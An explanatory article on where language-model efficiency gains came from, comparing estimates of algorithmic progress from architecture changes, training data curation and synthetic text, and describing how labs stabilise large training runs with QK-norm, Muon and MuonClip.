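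## How much of past progress came from better architectures?

The switch from LSTMs to transformers explains most of the software progress that researchers have traced to particular changes. Later architectural changes have added little by the same measure. Researchers reached both findings by extrapolating from small training runs to budgets about 100,000 times larger. Estimates of total software progress come from studies that instead fit curves to data on published models.

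### Three estimates of the total

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each one's size, amount of training data, date and loss on standard test texts. They fitted the 2022 scaling law to these records with one addition. They assumed that better software makes each parameter and each training token count for more as the years pass, so they replaced $N$ and $D$ with effective amounts:

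$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the publication year and $Y_0$ is a reference year. If newer models reach the same loss with fewer parameters and less data, the fit gives positive values for $a$ and $b$. Compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so effective compute grows at the rate $a + b$. The team found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

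Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, though later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023. The team called this extrapolation naive, and no pair of models in its data showed even a 10,000-fold gain.

Loss on old test texts misses much of what newer models can do. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore used capability scores that combine 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score is $k \log F + b$, where $F$ is its training compute and $b$ is the quality of its software. They estimated $k$ by comparing models within three Llama families, each of which used one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. Raising scores that much through compute alone would take $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, times as much compute each year. But this estimate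 depends heavily on $k$. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of four a year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives twenty, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who worked on both papers, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He included post-training and warned that the number might change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". Because yearly gains compound, a threefold gain each year becomes 243-fold over five years, while a tenfold gain becomes 100,000-fold.

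Ho also thinks such high rates look suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make the later recipe nearly a million times more efficient, although the two networks aren't that different.

### Whitfill's objection

The 2024 fit assumes that all labs have equally good software in a given year. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that they don't, and that labs choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their own algorithms are.

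Suppose one lab's algorithms are so good that it can release the best model with a modest dataset, while a lab with worse algorithms needs a huge dataset to compete. Extra data will then appear to do very little in the records, because the lab with the most data also has the worst algorithms. The fit will attribute more of the fall in loss to the only other variable in the formula, time, and so overstate software progress. If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit will understate it instead.

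In Whitfill's simulations, the bias was large in both directions. When true progress was 45% a year, the fitted estimate was 16.5% if good algorithms and large datasets tended to go together, and 93% if they tended not to.

A comparison with controlled experiments suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. In those experiments, the part of the loss due to limited data is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power of 0.37, but in the 2024 fit the exponent is only about 0.04. The estimated growth rate is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. If the whole growth rate were too high by that factor, the total gain would be about 3-fold instead of 22,000-fold, because the growth compounds.

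Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and accepts that the two powers could differ for many other reasons. Ho still described it as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill suggests running experiments in which the researcher assigns the algorithm and the amount of compute.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

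| Newer part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Position signal that rotates queries and keys | Position vector added at the start | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU function in the feed-forward layers | GeLU function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
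| Cosine schedule for the size of updates | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency. The team also built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 design, by reversing four of the changes at once. Based on the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. The components of the old transformer suited one another, so testing them separately in a modern network exaggerates how bad they were.

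Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates of their gains from other papers, about 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The team itself measured a gain of 7.9x from the LSTM to the modern transformer. Multiplying these four gains gives 76x, which is about 290 times too small to explain a gain of 22,000x.

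### Gains that grow with compute

The explanation may be that some gains are much larger when training uses more compute. To test this, the team trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. All trained on ordinary web text, with 40 tokens per parameter.

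The researchers took 1.9 as the loss that no model could get below. The rest of the loss fell as a power of compute $C$ for each design:

| Design | Loss above 1.9 falls as |
|---|---|
| LSTM | $C^{-0.067}$ |
| Retro transformer | $C^{-0.089}$ |
| Modern transformer | $C^{-0.093}$ |

The small difference between these powers has a large effect. Suppose an LSTM and a retro transformer have the same loss, and a lab then gives the transformer ten times as much compute. To match the transformer's new loss, the LSTM needs $10^{0.089/0.067}$, or about 21, times its original compute. The transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Over five such increases, it grows about 44-fold.

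The gain from the retro to the modern transformer grows by only about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. The team treats the changes between the two designs as scale-invariant, meaning they save about the same share of compute however much is used.

### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

The other scale-dependent gain comes from replacing the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues with the 2022 law behind Chinchilla, which recommends smaller models trained on more text. This change does not involve the network's architecture.

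Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of training models to measure it. They assumed the 2022 formula is right and used it to predict the loss under each rule. With $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, the 2020 rule recommends about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 2.22. The 2022 formula recommends about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, for a predicted loss of 2.12. By following it, a lab could have reached 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute.

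The same formula gives a gain of about 18 at $10^{24}$ FLOP but only about 1.2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, so a lab with the smaller budget had little reason to notice the mistake.

### Where a 3,360-fold gain comes from

The current version of the paper combines these results for a budget of $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, which it uses to represent leading models in 2023. The gains multiply, so their shares have to be calculated from logarithms.

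| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for

$$\frac{\log(352\times 3.7)}{\log(3{,}360)}\approx 88\%$$

Most commentary uses the first version of the paper, which had a total of 6,930 for 2023 and more than 20,000 for 2025. Gundlach and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract also has 6,930. Scale-dependent changes account for almost the same share in both versions, 89% in the first and 88% in the current one.

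The current total is 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, many small untested changes or errors in their own extrapolation could explain the difference.

Ho and colleagues (2024) also estimated the transformer's gain, at only 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about 20% of the software progress they measured. But their formula assumed the transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size, so it could not capture an advantage that grows with scale.

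The two studies also differ on how much the transformer contributed to overall progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that physical compute has grown about a million-fold since 2014. If we combine this with software progress on a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for about 8% of all growth in effective compute using their figures, and about 27% using those of Gundlach and colleagues. Either way, most of the growth came from using more compute. The 27% figure also depends on that increase in compute, because a 352-fold gain exists only at large budgets.

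### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The weakest part of the argument is how far it extrapolates. Ho notes that the LSTM runs in the first version used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the researchers extended their line across about five powers of ten. Over that range, a small error in the slope changes the result greatly. They tested this by making the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860.

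The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress throughout that range, so the conclusion about their share is more reliable than the total. But the test varies only the slope. It still assumes that both designs follow straight lines on a logarithmic plot for another five powers of ten, and nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check.

The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have done little comparable work on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM's learning rate as carefully as the transformer's, and gave it one layer after finding that two did worse at every size. But they accept that a thorough search for better settings at every size could improve the LSTM's scaling. They also followed an older recipe that let the training signal travel back only 32 tokens, which may have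 kept the LSTM from learning connections between tokens farther apart.

The short training texts may have had the opposite effect and reduced the transformer's advantage. Both designs saw only 128 tokens at a time, and Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens.

Earlier research only partly supports the idea that transformers improve faster with scale. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that this was true of speech models when they compared transformers with LSTMs. In translation, however, Bansal and colleagues found little difference between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids.

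The experiments did not test better data or post-training. The threefold gain for data comes from other papers, one of which claims a tenfold gain for its own dataset. Better data could also change the slope, as a new architecture can, so a single multiplier may miss much of its effect. Patel and Han's September 2026 experiment compares data and architecture more directly.

### Why the rate depends on the comparison

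If gains grow with compute, "software progress per year" depends on which older architecture is used as the baseline, even for one series of models. Suppose a lab trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer design with more compute every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary transformer would stay at twofold, so progress measured against that baseline would be zero.

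Both numbers are correct. The lab would be getting more benefit from an old discovery by spending more on compute, but researchers would have found nothing new. A forecaster who sees only the 63% might mistakenly expect them to keep finding improvements at that rate.

The rate of progress also depends on the compute budget, so a university with a fixed budget has gained much less from ten years of better algorithms than a large company has. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates from the paper's first version that the total gain by 2025 was about 21,400-fold for a lab whose compute grew along with the frontier, but only 155-fold for one that stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research as showing progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times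 a year at the frontier.

### What has been gained since the transformer?

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses these experiments to estimate that improvements to the core learning algorithm, other than the transformer itself, have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. These include changes to architecture, optimisers and tokenisation, but not better data, long-context methods or faster chip code. He thinks the 8-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the fit, which counts the transformer's growing advantage as new progress each year.

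A commenter on his post objected that the 2024 dataset includes many models from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of compute. If later models were no better at the same compute, the fit should have shown it. The objection is fair in principle, but newer models also tend to use more compute, so the fit has trouble separating the effect of date from the effect of compute, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

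Byrnes checked his estimate against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, around 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could come from cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), faster code (2.5) and better data (8). He chose these factors to show that his account can fit the total, so they are not independent evidence for it. He also says he has no experience training language models.

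Another commenter argued that the experiments tested only six changes, and listed about 15 others that DeepSeek and Moonshot use. One of these, the Muon optimiser, may give a twofold gain by itself. One author replied that the paper covers only changes up to the first half of 2023. The team considers Muon, compressed key-value caches, longer contexts and reinforcement learning important, but they fall outside that period. A second author has rejected the idea that better data must explain whatever the paper leaves unexplained. The experiments measure loss, so they can't show what caused improvements in benchmark scores.

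If the experiments missed a large gain, it most likely came from mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but if either is roughly right, architecture has contributed considerably more since 2018 than the 2.6-fold figure suggests.

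Counting FLOP also leaves out the benefit of changes that only save memory, such as sharing keys and values between attention heads. For normalising vectors before each layer, it includes the 1.87-fold compute saving in the small model, but not the benefit of making large training runs succeed that would otherwise have failed.

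## How much came from better training data?

Measuring what better text adds requires experiments that vary the text, not just the architecture. In the most direct test so far, from September 2026, Patel and Han trained small models using the methods and public datasets of different years. Better data saved more compute than better models did. Data's advantage over better models is probably smaller at the frontier, because large models seem to depend less on clean text.

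### How web pages become a training corpus

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, records how much of the archive was left after each step:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extracted from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| Simple rules against spam, very short or long pages, and text not in English | 38.8 billion |
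| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of passages that recur across pages, such as footers | 9.7 billion |

Extraction separates a web page's text from its menus and layout code, and the choice of software affects how much text remains. *AICC* (2025) compared two extractors on the same archive files. After identical filtering, one left 372 billion tokens and the other 317 billion.

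Software finds near-copies by comparing the sets of short word sequences in two documents. If the documents share 300 sequences and each has 50 of its own, the overlap is 300 out of 400 distinct sequences, or 75%. Near-copies are very common on the web. In *InfoLaw* (2026), removing them cut 15 trillion English tokens to 3.7 trillion.

A small classifier then scores the remaining documents for quality. Olmo's developers trained theirs to tell ordinary web pages from good examples, which included Reddit explanations and conversations with chatbots. A high score therefore partly reflects how similar a document is to the questions and answers a chatbot handles.

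Next, the developers choose how much of each source to use. Olmo's team trained many tiny models, each with 30 million parameters and a different mixture, and fitted formulas that predict test scores from the proportions. The team then picked the mixture with the best predicted scores, while limiting how often any source could repeat. The chosen mixture has 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from the web. Code and mathematical web pages were scarce, so the mixture repeats the code about 3 times and the mathematical pages about 4.5 times.

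Olmo's team used 100 billion tokens for mid-training, less than 2% of the size of the main corpus. A small but valuable source can therefore make a difference in mid-training when it would have had little effect earlier. The team also kept exercises out of the main corpus because they raise benchmark scores so much that they could hide the effects of other data choices.

Many developers also add synthetic text, often by having a language model rewrite web pages. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus are synthetic. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), a model trained on equal amounts of rewritten and ordinary web text did better overall than one trained without the rewritten text.

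### The same model on different text

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, measured what these choices are worth. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter transformer many times, always on about 21 billion tokens, and changed only the text. Each run took about $1.5\times10^{20}$ FLOP. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks:

| Training text | Score |
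|---|---|
| FineWeb pages with a low rating for educational value | 8.83 |
| FineWeb pages with a high rating | 11.82 |
| DCLM, a strictly filtered web corpus | 13.77 |
| Half high-rated FineWeb pages, half such pages rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.31 |

Rewriting raised the score by 3.5 points over high-rated pages alone, slightly more than the difference between low-rated and high-rated pages. But the gain depended on the form of the rewriting, since turning pages into textbook-like passages gave a score of 11.81, no better than leaving them unchanged. One of the benchmarks tests school mathematics, so the mathematics problems may have helped partly because they resemble the test.

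### Patel and Han's experiment

Patel and Han compared the effect of better training data with the effect of changes to the model. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and include the optimiser and training settings as well as the architecture. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and was filtered with a trained classifier.

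They trained combinations of recipes and corpora at five compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP, all with the same tokenizer and text length. At each budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of 10 fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss on a fixed test text would have favoured whichever corpus resembled it.

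At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, and the improvement in model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, and data's share in logarithms is

$$\frac{\log 12.0}{\log(12.0\times3.7)}\approx 65\%$$

Patel and Han found that the gains from the recipe and the corpus were mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of the two at $3.16\times10^{18}$ FLOP, and a sum of one number for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in scores. The other 12% includes both interactions and random noise, which can't be separated because they trained each combination only once.

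However, their direct comparison of the full 2019 and 2025 combinations gave a smaller gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years instead of 44-fold. Even when improvements in score add up at one compute budget, the compute savings may not multiply. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, data accounts for 92% of the 15-fold gain when it is added first and 52% when it is added second. Data contributed more than half in both cases, but the 65% figure is only approximate.

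Which data counts as better also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus that includes medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material does little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They also warn that their error bars understate the uncertainty about the model recipes, because they could not tune every setting.

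They think the most important effect of model research was to make much larger runs possible, by preventing failures and saving memory. Their main reservation is that the 3.7-fold gain leaves out this benefit, because all their runs were small enough for a 2019 recipe to handle. The largest pretraining runs today use tens of millions of times more compute than theirs.

### Do large models still need clean text?

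Patel and Han also suspect that better data helps small models most. A small model has little capacity to spare for junk text, while a large one may be able to learn from it without losing anything useful. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this idea with a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens. They trained models of several sizes for increasingly long runs, repeating the text as needed.

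A model with 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing better on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample after enough training. The 330-million-parameter model even improved when the team added documents with their words in random order. The researchers argue that such documents can still help because shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" and "Paris" close together.

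The larger the pool of text, the more compute a model needs before unfiltered text works better than filtered text, so this doesn't mean that labs should stop filtering now. For a 240-trillion-token pool from Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that this happens near $10^{30}$ FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. In one version of the projection, they assume 600 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, such a run would train a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with about 17 trillion parameters. The projection is a long extrapolation, since the largest pool they tested was 24,000 times smaller.

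Very strict filters can become a problem much earlier. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), training only on the top quality tier made results worse past about $10^{21}$ FLOP, and including lower tiers helped more as compute grew. Every document in that experiment had a quality label, which may have helped the model use the poorer ones. Jha, Li and colleagues found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) that one pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over strictly filtered text, and they expect a compromise to beat both.

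By contrast, German models in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) did better with many passes over a strictly filtered set than with fresh unfiltered text. The best filter seems to depend on the language, the amount of text and the compute budget. But filters chosen for runs of $10^{19}$ FLOP are probably too strict for frontier models, so the 12-fold gain likely overstates what the same filters would save there.

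### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

In August 2025, a year before that experiment, Beren argued that forecasters usually split AI progress into compute and algorithms, so they credit algorithms with improvements that came from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, but performs far better. Beren attributed almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks models are tested on.

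Beren compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the 20th century. A child who has spent years preparing for an exam will beat an equally gifted child who has never seen one. Similarly, developers have moved from almost uncurated web pages to synthetic problems and expert-written answers that cover the skills that benchmarks test. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

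The essay offers no measurements, and its comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 doesn't separate the effect of better text from that of more text. But Beren proposed training both old and new architectures on both old and new datasets, and bet "very substantially" that the datasets would matter more. Patel and Han's results support that bet at small scale.

Beren was pessimistic about the pace of progress, arguing that if companies must pay experts to cover one skill after another, models still lack people's general ability to learn. One reader replied that progress from better data still counts as progress. Another argued that companies could keep finding missing skills and building data for them until AI had automated most jobs, and that AI was already speeding up this work. That reader also pointed out that models improve at some tasks without training on them, citing Claude's progress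 at Pokémon.

One commenter noted that the results of Gundlach and colleagues, read naively, leave at most a 3-fold gain for data over 11 years. But the commenter added that those results measure loss, which better data may affect much less than performance on tasks. Fogelson, a co-author of the work, agreed that the link between loss and task performance is not straightforward. Another commenter made a better objection to Beren's argument, citing nanoGPT, a project that has trained a 124-million-parameter model with much the same modern techniques as Gundlach and colleagues tested. According to this commenter, the project gained more than 10-fold, compared with about 3-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' model of about 3 million parameters. If this is right, small experiments understate what better algorithms contribute.

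Data progress may also be easier to automate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones AI researchers could find by training models on different text and comparing the results.

### Distillation and synthetic text

Developers can also use one model to produce training data for another. In distillation, a student model learns from the output of a stronger teacher model. The student may imitate the teacher's text, or it may learn the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "cello" 60%, "violin" 30% and "case" 10%, the student learns that "violin" was also a reasonable choice, whereas ordinary text shows only the word the writer used.

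At any given level of ability, models become about three times more efficient to run each year, even after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of this to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is a better explanation for small models catching up than for progress at the frontier, where a lab has no stronger public model to distill from.

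Distillation also makes it hard to separate data from compute. Suppose a lab trains a 3-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens, which takes $1.8\times10^{22}$ FLOP. If a teacher with 100 billion active parameters generated those tokens, that took about $2\times10^{23}$ FLOP, or 11 times as much. A study that counts only the student's training compute would attribute the improvement to better data, even though producing that data required the teacher's compute. Filtering can raise the same issue, since filters may also depend on large models. FineWeb's educational ratings, for example, come from a classifier that relies on the judgements of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

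Rewriting web pages takes much less compute. Niklaus and colleagues used a generator with 1 billion parameters for their mathematics problems. Writing 10.5 billion tokens with it takes about $2\times10^{19}$ FLOP, around a seventh of the compute used to train the student. This generator led to a score of 15.31, compared with a slightly lower 14.76 for one with 27 billion parameters and a clearly worse 13.80 for one with 270 million. Above a minimum size, the benefit seems to come mainly from presenting the source text in a more useful form, rather than from knowledge that the generator adds.

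Patel and Han didn't test synthetic text. Most of their corpora are selections from the same web archive, and selecting better text from it can help only up to a limit. They expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall if synthetic text can do little to extend the supply, but they see no particular reason to think that synthetic text can't extend it.

### How much human text is left?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the supply of public human-written text at about 300 trillion training tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. It projected that models would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from Epoch AI of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

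The date depends mostly on how fast training sets grow. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, from April 2024, Epoch AI's director said that the amount of data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year, while the amount used for training was tripling each year (growing by 200%). At that rate, a training set of 28 trillion tokens, like Nanbeige's, would reach 300 trillion in just over two years.

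Good text is already much scarcer than these totals suggest. Strict filtering reduces the Common Crawl pool from 240 trillion tokens to about 3.8 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens.

New web pages may not relieve the shortage of training data. *A third of the new web is now machine-written* (Linford, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly half a million English-language pages. More than a third of those published since ChatGPT's launch showed signs of AI authorship. It is still unclear whether such text harms pretraining, since rewritten text can help. The shortage is worse in some languages. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

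Labs can also train on the same text several times, but this works less well for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Jha and colleagues kept the total number of training tokens fixed and replaced fresh text with repeats. A dense model with 80 million parameters could repeat its data about 8 times with little harm. An MoE with the same number of active parameters started to get worse at 4 repeats, and at 32 it performed worse than the dense model. The harm depended on total rather than active parameters.

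The team found that the router's assignment of tokens to experts becomes fixed early in training. Each expert therefore keeps training on much the same small part of the text, which the team thinks makes that part easier to memorise. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced the problem. With strong dropout, MoEs beat dense models even at 64 repeats, but nothing the team tried fully matched training on fresh text.

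The largest model in these experiments had 8.5 billion total parameters, so it is unknown how many times a trillion-parameter MoE can usefully train on the same text. The result still suggests that data and architecture are less independent than Patel and Han found, because MoE, which their experiment did not cover, seems to increase the need for fresh text.

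## How do labs keep a large training run from failing?

A training run that occupies thousands of chips for months is much more fragile than the small runs in Patel and Han's experiment. The arithmetic can go wrong, making the loss jump suddenly (a loss spike) or rise and never recover (divergence). A chip, cable or disk can break. A bug can also damage the model while training appears normal. Labs therefore limit how large the numbers in the network can get, save copies of the model so they can restart, and train small models first to learn what a healthy run looks like.

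### How attention scores blow up

For an attention layer to concentrate on one token, that token's score must be far above the others. Larger queries and keys spread the scores further apart, so training tends to enlarge the query and key weight matrices.

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the query and key matrices each grow tenfold, the scores grow a hundredfold, to 200 and 100, and the second token's weight falls to about $10^{-44}$. The softmax is then saturated, meaning small changes to the scores barely affect the weights, so training can't correct bad weights gradually. But because the keys are larger, a given change in the query matrix also moves the scores further. A single update can reverse the order of two scores and completely change the layer's output.

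Low-precision arithmetic makes this worse. In the 16-bit format FP16, any number above 65,504 overflows to infinity, which ruins every later calculation that uses it. The more common BF16 format has a much larger range but fewer digits. After 1,000, the next number it can represent is 1,004, and a difference of 4 between two scores changes their relative weights 55-fold. The wrong weights lead to bad predictions and a large gradient, and the resulting updates can undo a lot of learning within a few steps.

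Loss spikes can come from updates that are too large, as well as from attention. If the loss is shaped like a valley with curvature $c$ and the learning rate (the size of each update) is $\eta$, an update multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta c$. When $\eta c = 2.5$, that factor is −1.5, so every update overshoots the bottom and lands further up the opposite side. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reviews this and several rival explanations and treats the cause of spikes in large runs as an open question.

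When the loss spiked during training of its 2022 model PaLM, Google went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and skipped some of the data. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that, in small models, skipping the batches that triggered a spike only postponed the next one.

### QK-norm and the Marin 32B run

QK-norm rescales each query and key to a standard length before the layer compares them. With 128 numbers per key, the score then can't exceed $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3, times a multiplier that the designers choose or the model learns. This limit holds even if the matrices that produce the queries and keys grow during training.

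Marin, an open project run by the non-profit Open Athena, added QK-norm in the middle of a training run. Its 32-billion-parameter model was a larger version of an 8-billion-parameter model that had trained without trouble. According to Marin's retrospective, the loss spiked more often this time, but the team tolerated the spikes at first because the loss kept recovering. Marin's notes from the run show that the optimiser's updates always grew just before the loss did, so the team tried to stop the spikes at that stage. It lowered the cap on gradients from 1.0 to 0.2, then capped the updates themselves, then skipped suspicious updates.

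At 80,000 steps the spikes became unavoidable. Rebuilding the optimiser's stored history helped for only a few thousand steps, and changing the optimiser also failed. The team then added QK-norm and continued from the same parameters. The loss jumped once, recovered within about 10 billion tokens and stopped spiking. Ten billion tokens is roughly 300 steps, or 0.16% of the 6.4 trillion tokens used to train the final model.

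Size alone doesn't explain why this model needed QK-norm. A trial run with 70 billion parameters had been stable without it, and Meta trained even larger Llama 3 models without it. Better-chosen learning rates might have been enough to keep this model's training stable.

### Muon and MuonClip

The standard optimiser, AdamW, divides each parameter's average gradient by that parameter's typical gradient size, so that all parameters move at similar rates. Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. Any matrix of averaged gradients $M$ can be split into separate directions, each with its own strength:

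$$M = U\Sigma V^{T}$$

The strengths are the entries of $\Sigma$, and usually a few are much larger than the rest. Muon sets them all to about 1, so its update is close to $UV^{T}$ and changes the weights about as much in the weak directions as in the strong ones.

Calculating the split exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which chips do quickly. In the simplest version, each round replaces a strength $s$ with $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00.

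The usual figure for Muon's benefit comes from Liu and colleagues (2025), cited in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). They found that at around a billion parameters, Muon matched AdamW's final loss with about 52% of the training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimiser more thoroughly and found smaller gains for this type of optimiser, about 1.4 at 100 million parameters and 1.1 at 1.2 billion. Much of the difference probably comes from how well each team tuned AdamW. If the gain keeps shrinking as models grow, Muon adds little at the frontier, but testing this directly would require two flagship runs.

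Muon also made training less stable. In Moonshot's experiments, attention scores exploded more often with Muon than with AdamW, and passed 1,000 in a medium-sized model. QK-norm didn't suit Kimi K2 because it needs the full keys, and Kimi K2 generates text from a compressed cache without building them. Moonshot instead used MuonClip, which checks the largest score $S$ in each attention head after every update. If $S$ is above 100, MuonClip multiplies the head's query and key matrices by $\sqrt{100/S}$. For example, if $S$ is 400, it halves both matrices, which brings the score down to 100.

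According to Moonshot's 2025 report on K2, 12.7% of attention heads needed this correction at some point in the first 70,000 steps. After that, the scores stayed low without it.

### Slow failures in the output layer

Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, which finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, has limits on many parts of its network. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes QK-norm with a fixed multiplier and an optimiser called Hyperball, which holds the overall size of most weight matrices constant. The starting weights are random numbers with a typical size of $0.5/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the model's vectors. A sum of $d$ random terms grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so each layer's initial output is about half the size of its input at any width. mHC constrains parallel residual streams for a similar purpose.

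Limiting the growth of one part of a model can cause another part to grow instead. Hyperball held Marin's output matrix at a constant size, but the scaling factor just before it kept increasing. The loss eventually diverged in long test runs without z-loss, a penalty on large output scores, so the team kept the penalty in its recipe.

Chen and colleagues call such delayed failures time bombs. They trained two models with 404 million parameters at different learning rates on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times as many as the Chinchilla rule of thumb recommends. The two loss curves were almost identical for most of the run. Then the model with the higher learning rate started to get worse and never recovered.

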